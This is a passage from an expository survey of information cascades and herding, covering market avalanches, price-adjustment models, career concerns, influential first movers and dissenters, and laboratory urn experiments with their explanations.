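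Waiting can produce a sudden rush. In a model by Zhang (1997), which the survey describes, people know how accurate their own signals are but not how accurate others' are. The best informed person has least to gain from watching others, so she acts first, after a period in which nobody acts. Everyone else then copies her immediately, which would look like an avalanche to an onlooker even though the consensus rests on her signal alone.

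A collapse can also start when nobody acts. In a model by Chamley and Gale (1994), more people receive an opportunity to invest when conditions are good, so each investment encourages others to invest. If nobody invests in one period, nobody learns anything that would make them invest in the next, and investment stops for good. According to Romano, a surge of investment happens in this model only when it benefits the group, but a collapse can happen even when it doesn't. Collapses also become more likely as people can react to one another faster.

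Hart and Tauman (2004), in *Market Crashes Without External Shocks*, went further and modelled traders who receive no new outside evidence. The traders do not communicate or coordinate, and they learn only from what they see in the market each day. A crash can still follow a long period in which nothing changes, because traders can infer from an uneventful day that the others didn't know enough to sell. Looking for the news that set off a crash may therefore be a waste of time.

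### Prices that adjust

The restaurant queue and the binary model both assume that joining the crowd costs the same regardless of its size, but shares become more expensive as people buy them. Avery and Zemsky showed in 1998 that this prevents cascades in simple markets. Romano illustrates their argument with a short example, which works the same way at p = 0.7.

Ann has a favourable signal and buys, so the price rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If Bob's signal is favourable, he values the share at 0.845 and buys. If it is unfavourable, he values it at 0.5 and sells. Either way, his trade reveals his signal, and the price adjusts. If he buys, Carol faces a price of 0.845 and values the share at either 0.927 or 0.7, so she also follows her own signal. The price always lies between each trader's two possible valuations. Nobody gains by copying, because the price already reflects everything earlier trades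 revealed.

Laboratory markets mostly support this. Romano describes an experiment by Cipriani and Guarino (2005) in which cascades developed when prices were fixed but not when they were flexible. The flexible prices still did not reflect all the traders' information, because people often ignored their signals and either stayed out of the market or traded against it.

One reply to Avery and Zemsky is that trading costs money, as in Lee's model. Romano showed that cascades also occur when market makers bear a fixed cost for each trade, even though they compete and adjust their prices. If the cost is instead proportional to the price, trading a very cheap asset costs almost nothing, so people keep acting on their signals when prices are low. Cascades then form mainly at high prices, which could explain why sudden falls are more common than sudden rises. The experimental support is weaker.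 When Cipriani and Guarino added a fixed cost to their laboratory market, people tended to stop trading as predicted, but the cost had no significant effect on how well prices reflected the public evidence.

Avery and Zemsky themselves offered another reply, which is that a single price can reflect only one kind of uncertainty at a time, while traders may be unsure about several things. For example, the market maker may not know whether anyone has received news, or what share of traders know the asset's value for certain. In the simulation that Romano describes, a run of purchases hardly moves the price at first, because the market maker thinks news is unlikely. Traders with weak signals see the run and buy regardless of their own signals. Eventually the market maker concludes that there is news and that well-informed traders are buying, and the price jumps to nearly 1. At that price the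 poorly informed traders stop buying. If few traders knew the value for certain, trading dries up, the market maker realises his mistake, and the price collapses to about one half.

That collapse is the reverse of an avalanche because it happens when the market maker discovers how little the buyers knew. It also requires an unlikely situation and a particular order of traders, so the economist Chamley doubted that it matters much in practice.

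Sudden avalanches can also arise when people choose when to act. The discussion paper *Rational Frenzies and Crashes* considers buyers who can buy now or later. The most a buyer will pay now depends largely on what she expects to pay if she waits, so buyers who value the item quite differently may be willing to pay almost the same amount now. One sale can then prompt many of them to try to buy at once, and the absence of a sale can make the price drop abruptly. A small change in one buyer's valuation can greatly change the average price, even though it reveals little about overall demand.

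People may also rush when they have no good reason to. In an experiment on market panics by Kendall (2020), summarised by the American Economic Association, participants tended to chase trends, which fed bad information into the price. They panicked both when, in theory, they should have and when they shouldn't have.

These replies show that avalanches are possible in markets, but the models rely on quite special conditions. Romano concludes from the experiments that cascades probably distort prices less than the early theory implied, and suggests looking at other causes of imitation, such as reputation.

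### What keeps experts quiet

The price objection is much weaker for doctors, scientists or policy analysts. When a share price reaches 0.95, a trader who correctly believes that the share is worthless can make almost twice as much as she could have at 0.5. An expert who doubts a consensus has no reward that automatically grows with it. She may become famous if she turns out to be right, but perhaps only after many years.

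Career risk is probably the closest equivalent to a trading cost, and it can matter even where prices exist. In a model by Dasgupta and Prat (2008), which Romano reviews, fund managers care about both their trading profits and their reputation for ability. As the price becomes more accurate, managers can profit less from a private signal. The damage to a manager's reputation from contradicting the previous manager then matters more, and managers start to ignore their signals. Experts outside markets have no trading profit to weigh against that damage.

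Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev explain how career risk can turn many separate failures into one sudden wave. A person whose project is failing may put off admitting it because the failure reflects on her ability. She has even more reason to delay if she expects an industry-wide shock, since she can then abandon the project along with everyone else and "blend in with the crowd." The shock may carry little information about her project, and most of what the wave reveals is old bad news that people had been holding back.

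Whether private information stays hidden also depends on the kind of evidence people receive. Halac and Kremer, in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, study a manager who repeatedly decides whether to continue or abandon a project. They note that banks learn more when a borrower defaults than when one repays in full, whereas an entrepreneur working on a new technology learns from a breakthrough. In fields that resemble banking, strong evidence against a practice tends to arrive as occasional failures, which the people responsible have most reason to keep to themselves.

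In Lee's model the strongest signals come out first, since they are worth the cost. A confidentiality agreement, by contrast, can hold back strong and weak evidence alike until a court order, a leak or an expiry date releases it all at once.

A more ordinary reason for silence is the effort of speaking. An expert with a mild doubt about an established practice might need months to write it up, and would expect most readers to side with the consensus. The stronger the consensus looks, the less she can expect to achieve, so people with mild doubts are likely to go quiet first, as traders with weak signals do. This silence need not involve preference falsification, in which social pressure leads people to publicly state a view they don't hold. The expert may say nothing, and others may count her as a supporter.

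When a respected colleague objects, speaking becomes both safer and more useful, and many experts may come forward within weeks. How much they add depends on how independent their evidence is. The hundred-person example assumed 98 separate signals. Suppose instead that the 98 followers had formed their views from only seven studies, each right 70% of the time and each read by 14 people, and that five of the studies were unfavourable. Onlookers would see 70 people against adopting and 28 in favour, almost the same split as before. But the studies would supply a net three signals against, and the belief in adopting would fall to 0.19, the level the group reached when two people changed their minds in turn and the rest copied them.

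## How well-informed or high-status people start and break cascades

People give extra weight to the choices of someone they think knows more than they do, so one such person can start a consensus or end one. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call someone a fashion leader if others believe that person's private signals are more precise.

In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else copies her. Suppose Ann decides first and her signal is right 71% of the time, while everyone else's is right 70% of the time. Bob, who decides second, copies Ann even if his signal disagrees with her choice, because her signal is slightly more reliable. Everyone after him does the same. The consensus therefore depends only on Ann's signal and is right 71% of the time.

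Now suppose that Ann's signal is right only 69% of the time. Bob trusts his own signal slightly more than hers, so he follows it whenever the two disagree. Carol can therefore infer both their signals. If they agree, she follows them, and if they disagree, she uses her own. The group now ends up on the right action 80% of the time, nine points more often than when Ann was right 71% of the time. Apart from Ann, only Bob does worse. He is right 70% of the time instead of 71%, because he no longer has a better-informed Ann to copy. Carol is right 78% of the time instead of 71%.

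A better-informed first mover improves on an ordinary one only if she is right more than 75.3% of the time. The same threshold applies to an early public disclosure.

One way to prevent cascades is to have the best-informed people decide last. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that some courts, such as those of the US Navy, still do something similar. This is weak evidence that courts worry about cascades, since the same rule protects junior judges who are afraid to contradict senior ones. Voting in this order is also only a partial solution. To rule out a cascade, each judge would have to be better informed than all the earlier ones combined. If the first judge is right 60% of the time, the fourth would have to be right more than 83% of the time and the fifth more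 than 96%.

Outside courtrooms, the best-informed people may well go first, since they have the least to gain from waiting. If they do, anyone who wants to spread a new practice should persuade them first. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite two field studies in which people trying to bring about social change did better when they worked through community leaders. They also cite a study of Colombian peasant communities in which leaders had more schooling and followed the mass media more closely than their followers did. These leaders also had larger farms and higher social status, so their neighbours may have had other reasons to go along with them. The researchers concede that a first mover rarely decides everything, and that a more general model would give her disproportionate influence.

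### A better-informed latecomer

Suppose that an adopt cascade is under way at p = 0.7 and Grace arrives with an unfavourable signal of precision q. The social belief of 0.753 amounts to odds of 3.05 to 1 in favour of adopting, and Grace's signal multiplies these odds by (1 − q)/q. She rejects if the result is below 1, which requires q/(1 − q) to be above 3.05, or

q > 3.05 / 4.05 = 0.753.

To act on her own signal, Grace must therefore be more reliable than the consensus, however many people belong to it.

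If the others know her precision, they can infer her signal from her rejection. Henry, who is next, has an ordinary signal. If it is favourable, it multiplies the odds by 7/3, so his odds in favour of adopting are

3.05 × (7/3) × (1 − q)/q = 7.12 × (1 − q)/q.

He rejects in spite of his favourable signal if these odds are below 1, which requires

q > 7.12 / 8.12 = 0.877.

Above this second threshold, Henry rejects whatever his signal is, and so does everyone after him. Grace's dissent alone has started the opposite cascade.

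| Grace's precision | Belief in adopting after she rejects | Chance that the group ends up rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.49 | 64% |
| 0.80 | 0.43 | 67% |
| 0.85 | 0.35 | 71% |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 100% |

Between the two thresholds, Grace breaks the cascade and the people after her use their own signals. One more rejection then starts a reject cascade, while restarting the adopt cascade takes two adoptions in a row. The group therefore reverses about two thirds of the time, compared with one third after a contrary public disclosure of precision 0.7.

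The new consensus may be no firmer than the old one. If Grace's precision is 0.9, people end up assigning a probability of 0.747 to rejecting being right, almost the same as the 0.753 they previously assigned to adopting. One contrary disclosure of ordinary quality could break the new cascade too, unless Grace's precision is above 0.943.

Grace's agreement would also have carried information. If she is known to be right 90% of the time and she adopts, the belief that adopting is correct rises to 0.965, and it would take three contrary disclosures of ordinary quality to break the cascade. In this example, she is more likely to strengthen the consensus than to overturn it, because she has a 70% chance of adopting.

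As with a public disclosure, a moderately better-informed person does more good by arriving after a cascade has begun than by going first.

All this assumes that people know how good Grace's signal is. If they think she is no better informed than they are, her rejection will puzzle them, because an ordinary person would have adopted. In their general model, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people treat a surprising choice as if it were the expected one, so her dissent would have no effect. If people instead assumed that she had followed an ordinary signal, the belief would fall to 0.567 and the cascade would break. Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider made this second assumption when they analysed their experiments in *Herding with and without payoff externalities* (2007), and cited laboratory evidence for it.

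### Why one departure can outweigh a long herd

In the table, the belief in adopting falls below one half whenever Grace rejects. This illustrates Smith and Sørensen's overturning principle. A person who reasons correctly leaves a herd only if the other action looks better to her after she accounts for everything the herd reveals. The next person knows that she saw the same history and left anyway, so before he looks at his own signal, he should side with her, no matter how many people came before.

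The principle applies to herds of any length if signals can be arbitrarily strong. In an example from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the signal is a number s between 0 and 1, with probability density 2s if adopting is right and 2 − 2s if adopting is wrong. A signal very close to 0 is therefore almost conclusive evidence against adopting.

Suppose that a long herd has raised the belief in adopting to 99%. The next person rejects only if her number is below 0.01. This happens with probability 0.0001 if adopting is right and 0.0199 if it is wrong. A single rejection therefore changes the odds in favour of adopting from 99 to

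99 × 0.0001 / 0.0199 = 0.497,

and the belief falls from 99% to 33%. If the herd had raised it to 99.9999%, one rejection would still lower it to about 33%. A stronger consensus requires a stronger signal to justify leaving, and the two almost exactly offset each other. The dissent doesn't settle the matter, since the next person has about a one in four chance of going back to adopting.

This argument holds only if the dissenter saw the herd, reasoned correctly and wanted what everyone else wanted, and the others know this. Suppose one person in a thousand rejects regardless of the evidence, out of carelessness or a habit of disagreeing. When the herd is right, these rejections are about ten times as common as rejections made for a good reason. One rejection then lowers the belief that the herd is right from 99% to only 84%. If one person in a hundred is like this, the belief falls to 97%.

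The possibility of error also makes long herds harder to overturn. Suppose the belief has reached 99.99% and one person in a thousand rejects by mistake. A rejection then barely changes the belief, because a mistake is far more likely than a signal strong enough to justify leaving the herd. Others can therefore reasonably ignore a lone dissenter, even though the same rejection should overturn a consensus among people who don't make mistakes.

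A dissenter who never saw the herd may be sensible, but her choice reveals only her own signal. She has not weighed that signal against the herd's evidence, so her dissent is no reason to assume that her signal is stronger than the herd's evidence.

Differences in preferences cause a further problem, which Smith and Sørensen studied. Suppose some patients want a strong sedative and others want a mild one, and onlookers can see who takes a new pill but not what each patient wanted. A patient who refuses it may have learned that it is weak, or that it is strong. Beliefs can settle at a point where the same share of patients would take the pill whether it is weak or strong. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning. The patients still use their own signals, so they are not in a cascade, but onlookers no longer learn anything from their choices.

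### People who ignore the crowd

Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2018), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, studied groups in which a few people, whom they call revealers, always act on their own signals. Nobody can tell who is a revealer, but everyone knows how likely each person is to be one.

In a cascade, only revealers go against the consensus, so each dissent is as informative as one private signal. Agreement is much weaker evidence because most people would have agreed anyway. If p = 0.7 and one person in a hundred is a revealer, it takes about 210 agreeing choices to offset a single dissent. Over time, the number of dissents shows whether the consensus is right, since 70% of revealers dissent from a wrong cascade and only 30% from a right one.

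Revealers also make mistakes they could have avoided by following the crowd. If a tenth of the group were always revealers, the share of wrong choices would never fall below 3%. But if revealers become rare too quickly, a wrong cascade can continue after the last one has chosen. Peres and colleagues proved that the best compromise is for person number t to be a revealer with probability c/t, where c is a constant that depends on the precision of the signals. The chance that person t chooses wrongly then falls in proportion to 1/t, and no other schedule makes it fall faster.

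At p = 0.7, the paper's formula gives c ≈ 24. About 110 of the first thousand people would be revealers, but only about 280 of the first million. The thousandth person would have roughly a 0.7% chance of choosing wrongly. Without revealers, the chance would be about 15.5%, assuming, as the paper does, that people follow their own signals when the evidence balances. No real group follows such a schedule, but the result suggests that even a very large group needs few independent judges, as long as the others know roughly how common those judges are.

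Overconfident people can also break wrong cascades without meaning to. Peres and colleagues compare their revealers with the overconfident people in Bernardo and Welch's model. A wrong cascade can still last forever if these people give some weight to others' choices. The group is certain to learn the truth only if some people are so overconfident that they ignore everyone else. Bernardo and Welch's simulations suggested that the ideal share of such people shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

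Mild overconfidence can also make a correct consensus more likely. In the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a case where only Bob slightly overrates his signal and everyone else knows it. When his signal disagrees with Ann's choice, he follows it instead of tossing a coin. At p = 0.7, this raises the chance of a correct consensus from 0.753 to 0.806. Bob is no worse off, because the evidence favored neither choice.

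Dissent carries a greater risk of being wrong once a cascade has begun. If a person with an ordinary signal against the consensus dissents, her chance of being right falls from 57% to 43%, so she will not dissent if she judges her own signal accurately and cares only about being right.

### Precision and status

Followers can't observe a person's precision directly, so they have to estimate it. The psychologist Albert Bandura, whom Bikhchandani and colleagues quote, observed that people who are unsure whether to copy someone rely on cues such as age, speech, style and signs of wealth or expertise. Some of these cues are poor evidence of what the person knows. The survey's example is the basketball player LeBron James, whose choice of athletic shoes is an expert endorsement. His choice of an unrelated product should be less persuasive, but people may still pay attention to it because he is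 famous.

In the threshold calculations, Henry's response depends on what he believes about Grace's precision. Suppose Grace is famous for work in another field. Everyone, including Grace, thinks her signal is right 90% of the time, but in this field it is right only 70% of the time. If her signal is unfavourable, she rejects and the whole group switches at once. Someone who knew her true precision would still put the probability that adopting is right at 0.567, so in about 57% of such switches the group abandons a correct consensus.

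An unknown person with excellent evidence can have too little influence. Suppose that Grace is right 90% of the time but others treat her rejection as an ordinary signal. After she rejects the old consensus, it has a 75% chance of being wrong, yet the group returns to it about half the time. She could avoid this by publishing her evidence, so that others can judge it directly instead of guessing how reliable she is.

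Even a strong reputation in the right field doesn't show that a person has a precise private signal about a particular question. If a leading expert who has read the same few papers as everyone else leaves the consensus, she may have seen something new, or she may only have changed her mind about those papers. Onlookers faced the problem of telling which had happened when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, changed his view of the dangers of AI in 2023.

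Psychologists have found that people are more likely to copy others when they doubt themselves. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had failed at a task were more likely to imitate someone else performing it, and a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people who were less certain of their judgement were easier to influence. These results fit the theory of fashion leaders, but they don't separate the effect of reputation from that of knowledge. Experiments that place a better-informed person late in the line don't separate them either, because that person does know more.

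Drehmann and colleagues came closer to isolating reputation in a 2002 internet experiment. More than 6,000 people took part in the project, and the test of role models used 29 groups of 20. Participants chose in turn between two investments, A and B. They knew that A had a 55% chance of being the one that succeeded, and each received a private tip that was right 60% of the time. They could see what earlier participants in their group had chosen and how much each had earned in two previous, unrelated rounds. Everyone's tips were equally reliable, so in theory the earnings were irrelevant.

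Participants were nevertheless significantly more likely to choose A if the earlier person with the highest earnings had chosen it, whichever tip they themselves had received. The effect was larger among people whose own tip favoured B. People with a tip for A already chose A about 80% of the time even when the top earner had not, so there was less room for an increase. Age and sex had no detectable effect on how much people were influenced.

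Participants had some reason to follow the top earners, who picked the successful investment 62% of the time, compared with 56% for participants in general. This may be because high earnings partly reflected good reasoning. But a participant's own tip was right 60% of the time, so a top earner's choice was only about as reliable as the tip.

Seeing the earnings did not improve decisions overall. Participants made the choice the theory recommends 66% of the time, whether or not their group could see earnings. Those who should have been in a cascade followed the theory less often when their own tip matched the top earner's choice. The top earner's agreement may have made them more willing to trust their own tip over the consensus, even though the top earner's tip had been no more reliable than anyone else's.

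## What laboratory experiments show about breaking cascades

Laboratory experimenters hand out the private signals themselves, so they can check whether someone who joins a crowd is ignoring her own evidence. This is hard to know outside a laboratory, where nobody can see other people's signals. Economists have run many such experiments since 1997, and the cascades break at different times than theory predicts. People often leave a new cascade when they would do better to follow it, and stay in a long-running one when their own evidence should be strong enough to make them leave.

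### The urn experiment

Anderson and Holt published the standard experiment in 1997. Each round involved six participants and two urns. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held one *a* and two *b*. The experimenters picked an urn at random and kept their choice secret. Participants then took turns privately seeing one ball from it and publicly guessing which urn it was. A correct guess earned $2. This setup is the simple binary model with p = 2/3.

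Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, later counted the cascades in Anderson and Holt's 45 rounds. They defined a cascade as starting when one guess was two ahead of the other. In 64% of rounds a cascade formed and nobody went against it, and in another 27% one formed but somebody broke it. In theory, 99% of rounds should have produced an unbroken cascade. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment with ten people in line, and 62% of their 89 rounds produced an unbroken cascade.

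Most people in a cascade hold a signal that agrees with it, so researchers can learn little from their guesses about whether they would ignore their own evidence. They can learn more from people whose signal contradicts the cascade. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010), in *Fragility of information cascades*, calculated that Anderson and Holt's participants followed the crowd in 70% of these cases. They did so 64% of the time after two identical guesses and 80% after five. In theory, they should always have followed, regardless of the number of guesses.

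Even the people who followed may not have understood why they should. With these urns, simply counting guesses gives the same answer as careful reasoning. Anderson and Holt also tried a pair of urns for which counting fails. One held six *a* balls and one *b*, and the other five *a* and two *b*, so a single *b* was stronger evidence than three *a*s. Participants departed from the theory more often with this second pair. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested whether people reason as the theory assumes and found little evidence that they do. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

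Anderson and Holt tested public disclosure directly by drawing one or two extra balls in front of everyone after the fourth guess. In 13 cases, a participant in a cascade then had at least two draws against the cascade, which should have been enough to break it, but it collapsed in only five. Thirteen cases are too few to establish a rate, but a later, larger experiment gave a similar result.

### A better-informed group that watches

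Ziegelmeyer and colleagues designed their experiment to produce many cases in which a cascade ought to break. They recruited 96 students at the University of Strasbourg and divided them into six groups of sixteen. Nine students in each group formed a "low line", whose signals were right two thirds of the time. The other seven formed a "high line", whose signals were right four fifths of the time.

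The low-line students guessed in turn, and everyone could see their guesses. Each high-line student saw what the low-line student in the same position saw, but received a stronger signal and made a guess that nobody else saw. The experimenters could therefore test one high-line student after another against the same cascade without changing it. Each group played 15 rounds and learned the right answer after each one. A correct guess earned ten French francs, about $1.30 at the time, and a wrong one cost five.

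Of the two possible answers, A had a 55% chance of being right at the start, so the evidence never balanced exactly. In theory, one A guess starts an A cascade, while a B cascade takes two B guesses. A high-line signal is as strong as two low-line signals, which is enough to outweigh either cascade however long it has lasted. A high-line student whose signal contradicts the cascade should be 62% sure that an A cascade is wrong and 55% sure that a B cascade is wrong, so she should always break the cascade.

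This situation arose 107 times, and the high-line students broke the cascade about a third of the time. When the crowd's guess was ahead by three or fewer, they broke it at least half the time. After five or more identical guesses, they broke it only 15% of the time.

In the low line, where students should have followed every cascade, 24% of those with a contrary signal followed a single A guess. That share rose to 64% after two identical guesses and 100% after seven.

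In three of the six groups, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked students to estimate how likely each answer was and paid them for accuracy. The students' estimates were fairly accurate when they had only their own evidence. Before anyone had guessed, a signal for A should have made them 71% sure of A, and on average they reported 66%. A signal for B should have lowered their belief in A to 38%, and they reported 35%.

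The students had more trouble interpreting other people's guesses. In theory, someone without a signal should be 71% sure of A after one A guess and just as sure after five. The students instead became surer with each A guess, roughly as if every guesser had relied only on their own signal, in which case five A guesses would justify being 97.5% sure. About 97% of the students' own guesses matched the beliefs they reported, so most of those who stayed with the crowd did so because they believed it was right, not out of timidity.

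The high-line students had some reason to believe a run of identical low-line guesses. Many low-line students used their own signals when, in theory, they should have followed earlier guesses, so the run contained more evidence than a true cascade would. A rough calculation can use the 24% who followed one guess and the 64% who followed two, and assume that 80% followed longer runs. Five A guesses in a row then raise the odds on A to about 5 to 1, compared with 2.4 to 1 in theory. A high-line signal for B divides the odds by four, which leaves A slightly more likely, at about 55%.

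The results support this. High-line students were right 78% of the time, while players who reasoned exactly as the theory assumes would have been right 76% of the time. The low rate of breaking is therefore weaker evidence of faulty reasoning than it first appears. The reported beliefs are better evidence of it, since they rose more steeply than the guesses justified.

Low-line students did worse than the theoretical players, at 77% against 81%. The whole difference came from students who trusted misleading signals too much, which is a common mistake. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do we follow others when we should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report his finding that people went against their own signals less than half the time when they would have done better to do so, given how earlier participants had actually behaved.

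Kübler and Weizsäcker (2005), in *Are Longer Cascades More Stable?*, examined data from several laboratories and found that people were more willing to follow larger crowds. The later members of a crowd should in theory have added no information, but the pattern held in every game they considered, even those where the theory predicted the opposite.

### What happens in long sequences

Anderson and Holt's rounds ended after six guesses, and many of their cascades might have broken if the rounds had been longer. Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 guesses with students at two Californian universities, using signals that were right five ninths or six ninths of the time. Unbroken cascades occurred in only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 guesses and 8 of the 116 sequences of 40. A typical sequence contained several cascades, which formed, broke and formed again.

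In 84% of breaks, the participant who broke the cascade had a private signal that contradicted it. Breaks therefore gave later participants information, and more than 75% of those who guessed immediately after a break reacted sensibly by following their own signals.

Breaks were much more common than reversals. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right only about 21% of the time, and otherwise the group returned to its old mistake. Fewer than 6% of the correct cascades that broke gave way to a wrong one. Because of this difference, later cascades were right more often than early ones, and people with misleading signals guessed better as the sequence went on.

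Ziegelmeyer and colleagues write that most broken wrong cascades in the study gave way to correct ones. The working paper by Goeree and colleagues supports the narrower claim that when a group switched from one answer to the other, it went from wrong to right 63% of the time.

Most of these short-lived cascades broke early, so they need not contradict the persistent ones in Strasbourg. Goeree and colleagues also found that people with contrary signals were more likely to follow a cascade the longer it had lasted. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues reported that with the more accurate signals, the chance of collapse fell below 10% after a dozen identical guesses.

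More accurate signals also made cascades last longer, which the theory does not predict. Unbroken cascades formed in 5 of 172 sequences when signals were right five ninths of the time, and in 20 of 150 when they were right six ninths of the time. In one additional session with signals that were right three quarters of the time, 28 of 30 sequences produced a cascade that nobody broke, even though each sequence had 20 guesses.

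### Errors that everyone expects

One explanation is that people make mistakes and expect others to make them too. Goeree and colleagues use a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, and slip less often when the mistake would cost them more. If a person's belief that adopting is right is b, she adopts with probability

1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 − 2b))).

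The number λ measures how carefully people choose. When it is zero, people choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to never making a mistake. Goeree and colleagues estimated it at 6.12 from all their data.

If Carol is third in line at p = 0.7 and her signal is unfavourable, she is 57% sure that adopting is right, and by this formula she adopts 69% of the time. With a favourable signal, she is 88% sure and adopts 99% of the time. Because she adopts more often with a favourable signal, her adoption tells Dan a little about her signal. About six such adoptions give as much information as one private signal.

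Every choice in this model reveals some information, so a cascade in the strict sense never forms and the group eventually learns the truth. The model also explains why longer runs attract more followers, since they contain more evidence, and why signal accuracy matters. When signals are right five ninths of the time, a third person who follows two others against her own signal is right only 52% of the time. She loses almost nothing by ignoring them, so people often do, which breaks the cascade.

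Errors alone do not fully explain why people are reluctant to follow the crowd. Goeree and colleagues' model fit the data much better when it also allowed for people overweighting their own signals, and they estimated that people counted one signal as about two and a half. If signals are right two thirds of the time, a person with a contrary signal would lean towards following only once the crowd's evidence reached odds of about 5.5 to 1, when 2 to 1 should be enough.

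Ziegelmeyer and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which Kübler and Weizsäcker found similar distrust. Participants could buy a signal for a small fee. In theory, only the first person should have bought one, and everyone else should have copied her. Many later participants bought signals too, apparently because they doubted that the first guess was good enough evidence.

The error model does not explain the high line in Strasbourg. If people expect a realistic number of mistakes, a run of guesses by less informed students is only modest evidence, and a high-line student should keep trusting her own signal unless the run is extremely long. But the students became very confident in the crowd after only a few guesses.

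### Counting copies as evidence

The other explanation is naive herding, the mistake of counting copied choices as separate evidence, which Eyster and Rabin analysed in a 2009 paper.

Suppose that ten people in a row have adopted at p = 0.7. A naive onlooker multiplies the odds by 7/3 for each of them:

(7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,784.

She puts the odds in favour of adopting at nearly 4,800 to 1, but if the last eight people were in a cascade, the correct odds are about 3 to 1. The table adds a middle case, in which 30% of followers with unfavourable signals act on them, as in the urn experiments. The last column shows how many contrary public disclosures, each with precision 0.7, would be needed before someone with an unfavourable signal of her own would reject.

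| What the onlooker believes about the ten | Odds in favour of adopting | Belief | Contrary disclosures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first two, everyone copied | 3.05 to 1 | 0.753 | 1 |
| After the first two, most copied but some used contrary signals | 9.5 to 1 | 0.904 | 2 |
| Everyone used only their own signal | 4,784 to 1 | 0.9998 | 10 |

Naive followers can fall into the same cascades as people who reason correctly. A naive Carol also adopts after seeing Ann and Bob adopt, so the cascade that starts with her is still wrong about a quarter of the time. But when followers are naive, everyone in a wrong cascade is almost certain that it is right.

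Naive herding explains why the high-line students became so confident and why they seldom left a long run, but not why people so often refuse to follow a short one. Someone who overestimates the evidence in other people's choices would join a crowd too quickly, whereas in most experiments people join too slowly.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues tried to explain both patterns by estimating what students believed about one another's mistakes. Low-line students seemed to think that earlier students made more mistakes than they did themselves, which would make them slow to follow. High-line students seemed to think that the low line made fewer mistakes than they did, and that low-line students had little trust in one another's guesses. Anyone who believes both things will treat each guess as a careful report of the guesser's own signal, which comes close to naive herding. The estimates depend on a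 particular model of error and on 96 students, so they are better evidence that people misjudge how others reason than of exactly how they misjudge it.

The experimenters told participants how accurate the signals were and let them see every guess in order. Participants still acted as if long runs contained much more evidence than the theory implies, and they were partly right. As the theory says, a cascade is fragile when people know how little evidence it rests on, but it may be hard to break otherwise.

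A stubborn cascade might be easier to weaken with information about how it arose than with evidence about the choice itself. If the naive onlooker learned that the last eight people had only copied, her odds that adopting was right would fall from 4,784:1 to about 5:1, even without new evidence about the choice. Naive counting could also strengthen a reversal once it began. If people left one after another, she would treat each departure as new evidence and might become just as sure that adopting was wrong.

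### Students, urns and experts

Most participants in these experiments were students who won a dollar or two for a correct guess. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, instead tested professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues count the results as further evidence that cascades occur, which helps to answer the objection that only inexperienced people form them. But a trader knows no more than a student about which urn the experimenter picked, so the study provides little evidence about how experts behave within their own subject.

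Experts have some advantages over the students. They can see one another's reasons as well as choices, and they may know which colleagues ran their own studies and which adopted a view because it was standard. An expert who knows that a whole field relies on two old trials is like the careful follower in the theory, and one good new trial could change her mind.

Experts are worse off than the Strasbourg students in other ways. A young doctor who learns a standard treatment sees that nearly everyone uses it, but not who chose it first or how good their evidence was. The students had that information and still overestimated the crowd. They also learned the right answer within minutes and played again, while experts may wait years to find out whether they were wrong, if they ever do.

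Experts may also gain by agreeing with one another. Hung and Plott tested a version of the urn game that rewarded people for conforming, as some real proceedings do, and again saw substantial cascades. People who benefit from agreement have a reason to stay in a cascade even after they stop believing in it, so their staying gives little evidence about whether they are naive.

The experiments also provide little evidence on the theory's boldest claim. The high-line students received strong evidence in private and nobody saw their choices, so the results show how often a better-informed person departs from the crowd's choice, but not whether others would follow. Anderson and Holt's extra balls were public, but they produced only 13 relevant cases, in groups of six. Two 2025 papers on such games study optional disclosure and gender differences in how far people follow their own information,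 but these topics differ from a public disclosure to hundreds of professionals who have followed a practice for decades.

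## Telling a collapsing cascade from a response to new evidence

When nearly everyone abandons a view soon after a public event, the shift looks the same from outside whether people copied one another or each weighed the event separately. For example, Bikhchandani and colleagues listed the rejection of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989, which began in Poland and spread rapidly to other countries, among the sudden shifts that cascades might explain. In *Now out of Never*, the economist Timur Kuran argued instead that people had disliked their governments all along and had hidden it, so their beliefs may have changed very little.

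### Five possible causes

A consensus may reverse because a cascade based on little evidence breaks, or because an avalanche releases evidence that people had kept to themselves. It may also reverse through evidence-driven updating, in which a strong new finding reaches everyone and each person changes her mind because of that finding alone, without copying others. A change in payoffs or sanctions can alter what people do without altering what they believe. Surgeons who stop performing an operation because insurers no longer pay for it may still think it works.

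Finally, people may have been stating a view they didn't hold. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this preference falsification and modelled how it ends. In the model, each person chooses which side to support in public by weighing the benefit to her reputation, which is greater the more supporters a side has, against the discomfort of misrepresenting what she thinks. She ignores her own influence on the outcome because it is tiny.

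A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can produce a sudden shift. Let S be the share of people who openly oppose the government. Supporting either side in public earns a reward equal to that side's share, and misrepresenting one's view reduces that reward by c. A private opponent of the government gets S if she speaks out and 1 − S − c if she pretends to support it, so she speaks out once S reaches (1 − c)/2. A private supporter pretends to oppose the government once S reaches (1 + c)/2.

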